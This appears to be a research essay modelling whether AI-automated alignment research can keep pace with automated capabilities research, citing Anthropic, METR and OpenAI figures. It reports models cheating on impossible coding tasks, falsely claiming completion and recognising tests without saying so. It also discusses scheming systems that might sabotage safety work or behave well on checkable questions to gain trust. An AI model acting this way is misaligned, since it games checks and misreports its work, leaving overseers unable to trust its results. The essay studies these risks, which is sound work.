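If q is 1 and λ is the same in both fields, the formula is exact however unevenly capabilities input grows, provided alignment research was just keeping pace beforehand. The formula initially overstates the required share if q is above 1 and understates it if q is below 1, which is the dangerous error. Someone who believes that alignment gets only slightly harder as AI improves might conclude that 44% automation is enough to match a tenfold jump, when the field would start falling behind at anything below 68%. Surplus alignment knowledge could cover the gap until the requirement eased, but a field that had only just been keeping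 pace would have none.

The automated share needed at first can be much larger if λ is lower for alignment research than for capabilities research. If λ is 1 for capabilities research but 0.5 for alignment research, because parallel alignment work involves more duplication, then alignment research needs 100 times as much input to go ten times as fast. With σ at 0.5, the automated share needed at first is then 90%, whatever the value of q.

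## Can AI labour replace human labour in alignment research?

Nobody has measured σ for alignment research, so we have to infer it from how the research works and from what researchers expect to be difficult for AI.

Reasons to doubt that AI can replace alignment researchers affect different parts of the model. If every result needs some human work, σ is low. If AI cannot do certain tasks at all, f is capped below 100%. If AI research looks better than it is, research input (R) overstates what the field has learned, even when f is high.

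### How much checking does each result need?

Suppose that checking takes 10% of the hours in alignment research and only people can do it. If every result needs as much checking as before, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour (σ) is 0, and AI can speed up the research at most tenfold.

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour (σ) is 0.5, research output can grow at most a hundredfold. Staff freed from all other work would do ten times as much checking as before but spread it over a hundred times as many results, so each result would get a tenth of the checking it did before. For σ to be that high, something AI can supply in bulk, such as repeated experiments or reviews by other AI systems, must make up for the missing human attention.

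Humans could have very little attention to give each result. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as those people could read. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing power, that ratio would reach about a million within four years.

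This comparison exaggerates the problem, because researchers don't read every thought their colleagues have either. If one token in 10,000 ended up in a finished report, the thousand readers could just about read every report. But they would then rely on the reports to describe accurately what the agents did. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully once the first few rounds of results prove sound, as they do with other kinds of automation.

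Bowkis and colleagues propose a way for a small amount of human checking to cover more research. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to convey its findings. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much they had preserved. In a discussion of their paper, they also suggest that a better interface might help reviewers get more from AI-generated work. Either idea would raise σ if it worked, but the condensed studies would leave out any doubts that the original research had failed to record.

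### Research that people can and cannot evaluate

Some results are much easier to check than others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research, researchers check whether a quantitative measure improved. Capabilities research has many such measures, including how well a model predicts text from the internet. Alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users or games its tests. AI can most easily replace people in this kind of research. In Anthropic's experiments, the best method that AI agents found for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

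"Normal science" has no single measure of quality, so researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, and what the explanation predicts. People have a good record at judging such work, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and mathematical methods that expose mistakes. He puts a lot of alignment research in this category, including Betley and colleagues' discovery that fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it notably misaligned. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can look inside the models they study and run experiments at computer speed.

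In conceptual research, people can check a claim only by thinking about it and arguing over it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting work this way, and disagreements in both can last indefinitely. In alignment, conceptual research includes identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy and arguing from many kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because experiments and mathematics could test it.

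Carlsmith expects evaluation problems to obstruct automation most in conceptual research, which limits f in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that conceptual work takes 20% of the hours and AI does everything else. Research can then go at most five times as fast if σ is 0, or 25 times as fast if σ is 0.5.

Nobody knows the true percentage. According to Carlsmith, some alignment researchers think conceptual work is basically the only kind that counts, while others consider it basically irrelevant. He expects the path to a safe superintelligence to require more conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't need major conceptual advances. If he is right, people could do the conceptual work for the first stage themselves, and f would be limited only until they had built an AI that could do the rest.

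### When more research adds little knowledge

Even research that people have checked may contain errors. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed. If reviewers made unrelated mistakes, a second reviewer would catch many of them, but adding reviewers won't help with an error that everyone is prone to make.

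One such task is combining evidence into an overall assessment of whether a new AI model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

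An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance, before any research, that the model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which a model that isn't scheming always passes. If the assumption behind the test is correct, a scheming model passes half the time. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model always passes too.

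| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if each test has its own assumption | Chance of scheming if all tests share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

If the tests all share an assumption, the second ten add almost no information. A reviewer who didn't notice that the first ten shared it would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 35.

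Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice, and reviewers may not think to look for some of those that remain. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

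Current models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, partly because it is easy to show that a coding task is impossible, but it is harder to show that a safety argument is wrong.

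In the model, these errors lower the quality of research input. Poor quality alone would not be a serious problem if AI labour were abundant. In Tadepalli's task model, with f at 90% and σ at 0.5, AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff makes research input 93 times as large. If half of that AI labour were worthless, research input would still be 86 times as large, provided the other half was good and people could tell which half it was. When errors are shared, however, extra AI labour mostly produces more research with the same errors.

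Most fields eventually discover their errors by acting on their conclusions. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment may not have this option. A company that wants to know whether a research idea makes its models more capable can train a model and measure it. It can also judge vaguer work by its later effect on profits. The equivalent test in alignment would be to deploy a possibly misaligned superintelligence. Researchers therefore have to use safer, less direct tests, which may not track what they care about.

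Human alignment researchers can't run the dangerous test either, so this problem makes all alignment research less reliable, whoever does it. It is a particular objection to automation only because AI systems learn research skills largely from feedback, so humans will probably keep doing tasks without good feedback for longer, which again limits f. A commenter on the note also points out that AI has so far improved in small steps. If that continues, each model will be similar enough to the last for lessons about one to apply to the next, but if capabilities jump, tests on the old model may reveal little about the new one.

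*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that institutions hold alignment research back more than a lack of AI capability does. This matters for the model because f counts only the tasks AI actually does, not all the tasks it could do. An AI that is excellent at finding faults in other AIs adds nothing to f if the people responsible for safety have no access to it, or no procedure for acting on what it finds.

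Capabilities research also depends on institutions, but companies have a strong commercial reason to remove whatever slows it. The paper's objection is therefore most worrying if nobody has a similar reason to prepare for automated alignment research. However, people can remove an institutional barrier by deciding to, whereas they can't simply decide to make AI capable of a task that is beyond it.

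### Work that has to happen in order

The models so far measure research in hours, so 100 people working for a year count as much as one person working for 100 years. Some research can't be divided up like that.

In an example that circulated among alignment researchers in 2022, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, as separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AI takes over the 900, f is 90%, and Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up. The table shows what happens to the completion date if AI does those 900 person-years instantly.

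| Human researchers | Years to finish without AI | Years to finish with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 40 or more | 25 | 25 | 1 |

A field with four researchers gets the full tenfold speed-up, but a field with 40 gets none, because 36 of them could have finished the 900 person-years of automatable work while the other four worked on the long projects. Automation would free those 36 people, but they couldn't speed up the long projects.

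This matters for any trade between time and labour. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the long projects. A development that brought it two years closer would be disastrous even if it also did all 900 person-years of the other work.

For the four long projects, σ between labour and time is 0. The example also shows that f can be misleading when it averages over all hours, because the finishing date depends on how much of the *longest chain* of work AI can do. In the example, that share is zero.

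The figures are invented, and it isn't clear that alignment has any 25-year projects. The case for them comes from the history of science, where general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry each seem to have needed one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has advanced only after a new generation of students learned the half-finished theory early enough to see what was wrong with it.

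AI might shorten even this kind of work. If it could do the long projects itself at ten times human speed, they would take two and a half years. A newly trained model might also serve as the new generation, without the decades of waiting. But the work that looks most sequential is theoretical and also the hardest for people to check, so AI may take it over last. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide, so this argument is less of a concern for a field that can rely mainly on such observations.

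Capabilities research has its own sequential steps, such as training one model before starting on its successor. These also limit how far AI can bring the deadline forward.

### Which field is easier to automate?

Alignment research can be quite hard to automate and still keep pace if capabilities research is just as hard to automate. The researcher David Demitri Africa lists five properties that make AI take over a research task sooner: people can easily verify the output, the task is well specified, feedback arrives quickly, training data is plentiful and the task draws on few domains. Much of the engineering in alignment research fits this description well. Running a set of benchmarks on a new model is much the same job whether the benchmarks measure honesty or programming.

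Lermen points out that a model can't fake a high score on a test of ability, but it can behave well on an alignment test because it recognises the test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned this in only about 1%. An AI agent told to improve an alignment score might therefore raise it by making models better at recognising tests.

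A forecaster who spent about a week on the question scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. The safety areas were interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), alignment theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI), control of untrusted AI and tests for dangerous capabilities. The capabilities areas were pre-training, post-training, data generation, training efficiency and the software that lets models act as agents.

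Safety research averaged 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Combining his published scores and weights shows where the gap of 1.24 comes from.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
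| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Company incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Capabilities research gets much better feedback, but it also depends much more on computing power, and these two factors nearly cancel. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap to about 0.1. The forecaster concludes that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. That conclusion is therefore quite sensitive to how much computing power limits research, which the economic evidence has not settled.

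The scores are also subjective. They are a weighted average of the forecaster's judgements and ratings from three AI chatbots, with his judgements counting for more. He warns that the results are sensitive to the weights and that the model leaves out human bottlenecks and how well people can divide the work. No formula converts these scores into an automated share. Feedback and the need for insight affect how high f can go, the computing-power factor concerns σ between labour and computing power, and scheming affects the quality of research input.

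A reply to the forecast disputes the scores for task length. Once AI systems can reliably do tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test whether a new system is better is to give it even longer tasks, which is slow. Capabilities researchers will then have to speed up their evaluations or find quicker substitutes. The reply exempts efficiency work, where the model's abilities stay the same, and pre-training, where researchers can measure how well the model predicts text. Safety researchers could never run their most direct test, so they already use shorter substitutes, and AI that is good only at short tasks could still help them a great deal.

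This would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If every capabilities area got the lowest possible score for task length, the gap would still be about 0.7. Closing it would also require the capabilities score for feedback to fall from 7.5 to about 5. The reply's author came to think the point belongs mainly under feedback, so such a fall is at least consistent with the argument.

Short substitute tests make safety research easy to automate because they are quick and cheap, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that these tests will mislead people. Relying on them could raise f while lowering the quality of the research.

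### Why replacing people may be easier than it looks

The tenfold limit from human review applies only if research waits for reviewers. Carlsmith suggests that AIs could instead keep doing research while people read the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. A mistake could then spread through a lot of later work before anyone found it. That is acceptable while the only harm is wasted research, but someone still has to finish checking the results before the company relies on them to deploy a new model.

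People can also judge some results by how they were produced, without reading the results themselves. Someone who can't follow string theory can still trust a textbook on it because of its authors' reputations and the peer review behind it. Carlsmith calls this *process-focused* evaluation. For AI, it means studying how a system performs on questions people can check and using this to predict how it will perform on harder ones. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on moderately difficult ones. The results would be evidence of how well it would do on problems too hard for the researchers to mark.

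If this works, the human share of the work shrinks as output grows, because checking a system once takes the same effort whether it goes on to produce ten results or ten thousand. Suppose that half of the 10% spent on checking became a one-off effort of this kind, small enough to ignore. The limit on the speed-up would rise from 10 to 20 if σ is 0, and from 100 to 400 if σ is 0.5. But a mistaken judgement about the system would affect everything it produced. Bowkis and colleagues also note that people cannot directly confirm that a system performs well on tasks they cannot evaluate.

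Automated empirical research could help by improving the methods people use to check the rest of the research. Carlsmith proposes testing these methods on problems with known answers. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Each method that passed such tests would let AI take on more of the conceptual work, raising the limit on f over time. Carlsmith considers current models decent at philosophy, and better than most smart undergraduates.

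Companies have their own reasons to solve these problems, because they want AI to develop drugs, design products and plan business strategy, and success in those tasks is also hard to judge quickly. Methods that work there should carry over to at least the empirical part of alignment research. However, companies may develop them late if they concentrate first on automating AI research itself. A capabilities team misled by its AI also loses only a training run and can try again, while a mistaken safety assessment might not allow a second attempt.

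Alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments, so a shortage of computing power may limit the benefits of extra AI labour later in alignment research than in capabilities research. Carlsmith makes an exception for research on whether pre-training itself produces scheming models, because it could require many repetitions of pre-training, the most expensive step in building an AI system.

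Most of this optimism depends on the AI systems not scheming. A scheming system might sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas, and it might do so only in alignment. Good work in biology or programming would then no longer be evidence of good work on safety. The system could also behave well on every question people can check so that they would trust it on the rest. People would then have to judge each result on its merits, and the number of results they can check would again be the limit.

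## Do returns diminish faster in alignment research than in capabilities research?

Researchers can estimate the returns to software research (r) because they can measure its output in a stable unit, the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. They can use this unit even when the old and new models have little in common.

Alignment knowledge has no unit that keeps its meaning from one model to the next, so nobody can estimate r for alignment research, or θ, the percentage by which alignment knowledge must grow for each 1% growth in capability. Both are needed to calculate q, which is how fast alignment input must grow relative to capabilities input.

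### Possible units of alignment knowledge

The simplest possible measure of alignment progress is the failure rate on a fixed test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* uses a version called "safety headroom closed", which is the share of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score that a new training method closes. This share can't exceed 1, so progress on it has to slow down even if the research isn't getting harder.

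Counting halvings of the remaining gap, rather than the share closed, changes the answer. Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the search closed 65% of the measured gap, while Anthropic's own training closed 72% in the released model. The search therefore achieved 90% as much as Anthropic's training measured by share closed, and 82% as much measured by halvings. Neither figure shows what fraction of Anthropic's alignment knowledge the search rediscovered, because the score covers only ten known failures.

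A fixed test also doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that more capable models can cause bigger harms, so expected harm can rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose the failure rate halves every year, from 8% to 1% over three years, while the harm from each failure triples every year. The test shows an eightfold improvement, but expected harm has more than tripled.

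Another candidate comes from experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one, a stand-in for people training an AI smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues score methods by the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and a team of AI agents then reached 0.97.

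Whether that is a fourfold increase in knowledge depends on where we measure it. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it found no statistically significant improvement. An average score can also hide the errors that matter most, such as those examined in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), where the strong model is confidently wrong about questions on which its weak teacher is uncertain.

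The closest equivalent of computing efficiency would be the effort needed to reach a given level of assurance. Suppose researchers want 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the tests are a random sample of those uses, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a target ten times as strict takes ten times as many. For this narrow task, we can calculate that r is 1. But tests of one model are weak evidence about its successor, so researchers lose most of their accumulated evidence when the model changes.

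Random tests are also poor evidence about failures that someone is trying to cause. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, including by hostile users and under conditions absent from the tests. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses might occur every time for a user who knows the phrase that triggers it. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a loss of reliability will look like a reduction in the work needed for assurance.

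We could instead measure alignment knowledge by the most capable model that people can supervise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the supervisor and the supervised system. They also found that this relationship differs by task, so this measure has no single scale either.

If alignment knowledge is defined as the level of capability that people can supervise, θ is 1 by definition, because supervising a system twice as capable takes twice as much knowledge. The research is as hard as before, but all of the difficulty now appears in r. The separate values of θ and r for alignment research are therefore meaningful only after someone has chosen a unit for alignment knowledge, though their ratio, which enters q, doesn't depend on that choice.

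Gan measures knowledge by how far it reduces the risk of catastrophe. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so the field needs 5.8 halvings of the risk. The same unit works across models only because Gan assumes that knowledge gained on one model protects equally well against the next. Gan estimates that a year-long pause for safety research at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge carries over, but only to about 31% if half of it is lost as capability rises. These figures come from forecasters' judgements.

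### How fast the requirement grows

Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, the present generation requires 100 units of alignment knowledge, and the next requires 10 more. The requirements for later generations depend on how that increase changes from one generation to the next.

| New knowledge needed by each generation | Total after 5 generations | Total after 10 generations | Long-run θ |
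|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units every time | 150 | 200 | falls toward 0 |
| Twice as much as the last | 410 | 10,330 | 1 |
| Three times as much as the last | 1,310 | 295,340 | 1.6 |
| Twice as much as the last, until a general solution after 3 generations | 170 | 170 | 0 |

The first row is the easiest case for the plan to have each generation of AI align the next, and some evidence for that case comes from known failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, methods developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

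But a small step in capability could still add a lot to the requirement. Bowkis and colleagues expect both the number of misaligned strategies and the difficulty of detecting each one to rise with capability. If both rose in proportion to capability, the total work would rise with the square of capability. θ would then be 2 if we measured knowledge by the work it takes.

Growth could also be sudden. If a model learned *gradient hacking*, which means deliberately influencing how training changes it, every earlier result that assumed models can't do this would become unreliable at once. The Jones equation can't represent this, because knowledge in it never shrinks.

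A general solution would make the model wrong in the opposite direction. The requirement would stop growing, so θ and q would be 0, and the formula would give a required automated share of 0%. That is correct once the solution exists, but it leaves out the work of finding it, which has a deadline. Suppose a general solution would take 40 years at the present pace and people need it in 10. Research must go four times as fast on average, which requires an automated share of at least 50% if σ is 0.5. If faster capabilities research brings the deadline forward to five years, the minimum rises to 65%. The growth model also assumes that knowledge is useful as it accumulates, but nine tenths of a general solution might be useless.

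Wen and colleagues offer the proposal closest to a general solution. They think that solving weak-to-strong supervision in a general way would let AI take on research problems that have no clear score. Anthropic suggests, for example, using the same methods to train AI researchers to scope projects. But it is hard to know whether a solution is general. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, and those methods may stop working on stronger models.

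### How much the required share depends on returns

The table shows the minimum automated share of alignment research when capabilities input grows tenfold and σ is 0.5. As before, it assumes steady growth, a fixed alignment staff and unlimited AI labour.

| Returns to alignment research, relative to capabilities research | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 25% | 44% | 68% |
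| The same | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Half as high | 68% | 90% | 99% |

In the middle row, q is 0.5, 1 and 2. People can keep more than half of the work when q is 0.5, but only a tenth when q is 2.

Estimates of β in other fields do little to narrow the plausible range, since they differ about fifteenfold between computer chips and the whole US economy. With θ at 1 and the same λ for alignment and capabilities research, a difference that large in either direction means the required share could be anything from 7% to almost 100%. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because some of the fifteenfold difference comes from the choice of units, which cancel out in q. But central estimates of r differ about fourfold even among the five kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues studied, and a difference of that size would still allow anything from 24% to 99%.

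### Reasons to expect slower diminishing returns

Alignment research is a young field with many untouched problems. Wen and colleagues say they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Newcomers could therefore work on neglected problems instead of duplicating others' work. This is mainly a reason to expect a high λ.

Their experiment suggests that AI researchers need some help to avoid duplicating each other's work. Nine agents that all began without an assigned direction soon converged on similar ideas, and their best score was almost three times the human score. Nine agents given different starting points, each only a vague suggestion, reached more than four times the human score. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found no correlation between how broadly its agents explored and how well they did, so how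 much duplication hurts performance may depend on the problem.

The advantage of being a small field is also temporary. If AI labour became equivalent to a hundred times the present staff, it could quickly work through the neglected directions, and the field would no longer be small in any sense that matters for λ or β.

Better models might make alignment research more productive too. The growth model already includes part of this effect, because more capable AI researchers add to research input. But better models are also better subjects, since researchers can't study how a model hides a long-term plan until some model is able to make one. Gan, drawing on an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers a case in which, as capability rises, safety research becomes three times as productive. If half of earlier knowledge is lost, a well-timed pause lowers the probability of catastrophe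 to 27%, compared with 31% without the productivity gain. In this scenario, the threefold gain makes up for only a quarter of the damage from the lost knowledge.

### Reasons to expect faster diminishing returns

Researchers tend to solve easy problems first, and in automated alignment research they have chosen easy problems deliberately. Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single, objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people can work on vaguer ones. Rapid progress so far may therefore be weak evidence about progress on the remaining problems. Capabilities researchers also start with easy problems, so this pattern implies a higher q only if the difference in difficulty between easy and hard problems is greater in alignment.

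Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to think returns diminish faster in alignment research. As AI agents become more capable, they design more elaborate experiments, which are harder for people to evaluate. Current models often reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways, but researchers can't count on stronger models to do the same. Chan and colleagues likewise argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether safety is improving.

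There is a little evidence about the hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues report that researchers have made minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on reliably training AI to do tasks that people are bad at judging. This could be because returns diminish quickly or because the field has not yet found the right approach.

These arguments mostly concern different parts of the field. q may well be below 1 for known failures with good tests, where methods seem to carry over between models, but it is probably higher for failures that models conceal. If σ is below 1, the easy parts can't make up for the hard ones, so q for the whole field depends mostly on the hardest essential work.

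### What data would settle it

Researchers could measure q without defining a unit of alignment knowledge by bringing several successive generations of models up to the same safety target and recording how much alignment work each generation took. Suppose generations arrive at equal intervals and capabilities input grows 2.4-fold from one to the next. Then q is 1 if the alignment work also grows 2.4-fold each time, and 2 if it grows 5.8-fold.

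Anthropic's 60-hour search could be the first data point for known failures. Repeating it on later models with the same AI researcher and tests would show whether closing 65% of the gap still takes 60 hours. Applying the old training methods to those models would show how much of the earlier knowledge still applies.

Concealed failures need a different experiment, because researchers can't measure how long a problem takes to find if they never find it. Chan and colleagues mention studies in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and another team tries to discover it. Repeating these studies on increasingly capable models would show how quickly hidden objectives become harder to find, although a planted objective may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

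Even good data would take time to accumulate. Five generations of models give only four growth rates, and the researchers' tools will improve between generations. With four rates, researchers could probably distinguish a q of 0.5 from a q of 2 only if the work needed grew fairly steadily.

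## How much of each kind of research is automated today?

The condition for keeping pace compares the share of alignment research that is automated with the share of capabilities research that is. The most detailed public figure combines the two fields and covers only one company. The best evidence on alignment research alone comes from an experiment on a small part of it.

### Anthropic's index

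In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure comes from the R&D Automation Index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic divided its R&D into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and had its own models rate how far AI has automated each one. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, which created it for a list of over sixty research tasks. As Raj describes the scale in *AI is now building AI*, AI plays no part at level 0. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human involved. In August,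 more than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5.

The 26% is therefore the share of work where AI does most of each task. It is probably much lower than f. Work that Claude leads still takes some human time, but the 26% also leaves out the larger amount that AI probably does on work where it only collaborates. If AI does 90% of the hours where it leads, 50% where it collaborates and 10% everywhere else, f is about 56%.

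If the weights reflect how staff spend their time now rather than how they spent it before automation, the index will increasingly understate f as automation spreads.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that consistently overrated AI's contribution would inflate the 26%, but that bias alone could hardly explain a rise from under 1% in six months.

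The 26% figure covers all AI R&D, so it isn't the automated share of either field. Anthropic did separate safety from other work in its figures for computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D.

These percentages imply that the AI-driven share of computing power was roughly twice as high for safety as for everything else. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of computing power that week, 200 of them for AI-driven work. Safety would have used 60 units, of which 24 (12% of 200) were AI-driven, or 40%. Everything else would have used 940 units, of which 176 were AI-driven, or 19%. Changing the assumed 200 would change both shares but not their ratio.

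A single large training run planned by people can use more computing power than thousands of small experiments run by agents, and capabilities research has more of these large runs. The figures therefore don't show that AI does twice as much of the safety research. Anthropic also warns that safety research can take a lot of staff time without much computing power. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that its safety teams are far behind in using AI.

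One kind of safety work at Anthropic is almost completely automated, though it is monitoring rather than research. Raj reports that an AI system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and passes about 50 of them to people. AI therefore does 99.95% of that review by number of transcripts. But there was no such work to do before the agents existed, so it has no past human hours to count towards f.

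### From a share to a speed-up

The speed-up implied by Anthropic's figures depends on which levels count as automated, the elasticity of substitution (σ), and how much AI labour is available. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The last column of the table treats an agent's hour as equal to an employee's, which is a guess.

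| What counts as automated | f | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Speed-up with six times as much AI labour as staff, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only work that Claude leads | 26% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Part of each level, as in the example above | 56% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| All work at level 3 or above | 90% | 10 | 100 | 7 |

Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with a maximum speed-up of 1.4 to 100 times. Even with f fixed at 26%, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 more than doubles the extra speed.

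Some signs suggest that σ is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor agents, so they may be finding ways around the limit.

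A direct measurement of speed would avoid some of these assumptions, and METR made one in November 2026. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

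This happens to match the first row of the table at a σ of 0.5, but it is weak evidence for an f of 26%, because the table shows research input rather than progress. At a duplication parameter (λ) of 0.39, the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, the sevenfold increase in the last row would at first make progress 2.1 times as fast. That is also well within METR's range, so the measured speed-up fits both an f of 26% and an f of 90%.

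METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as promising the company's own analysis within weeks.

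Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimate they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered informal Slack polls with little thought, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The same doubts apply to the fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation.

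METR did find agreement about the kind of help AI gives. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, though they described signs that this could change soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated R&D.

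### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

The claim covers which tasks AI can do, but not how much of OpenAI's research consists of those tasks. People also still help with many of them. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

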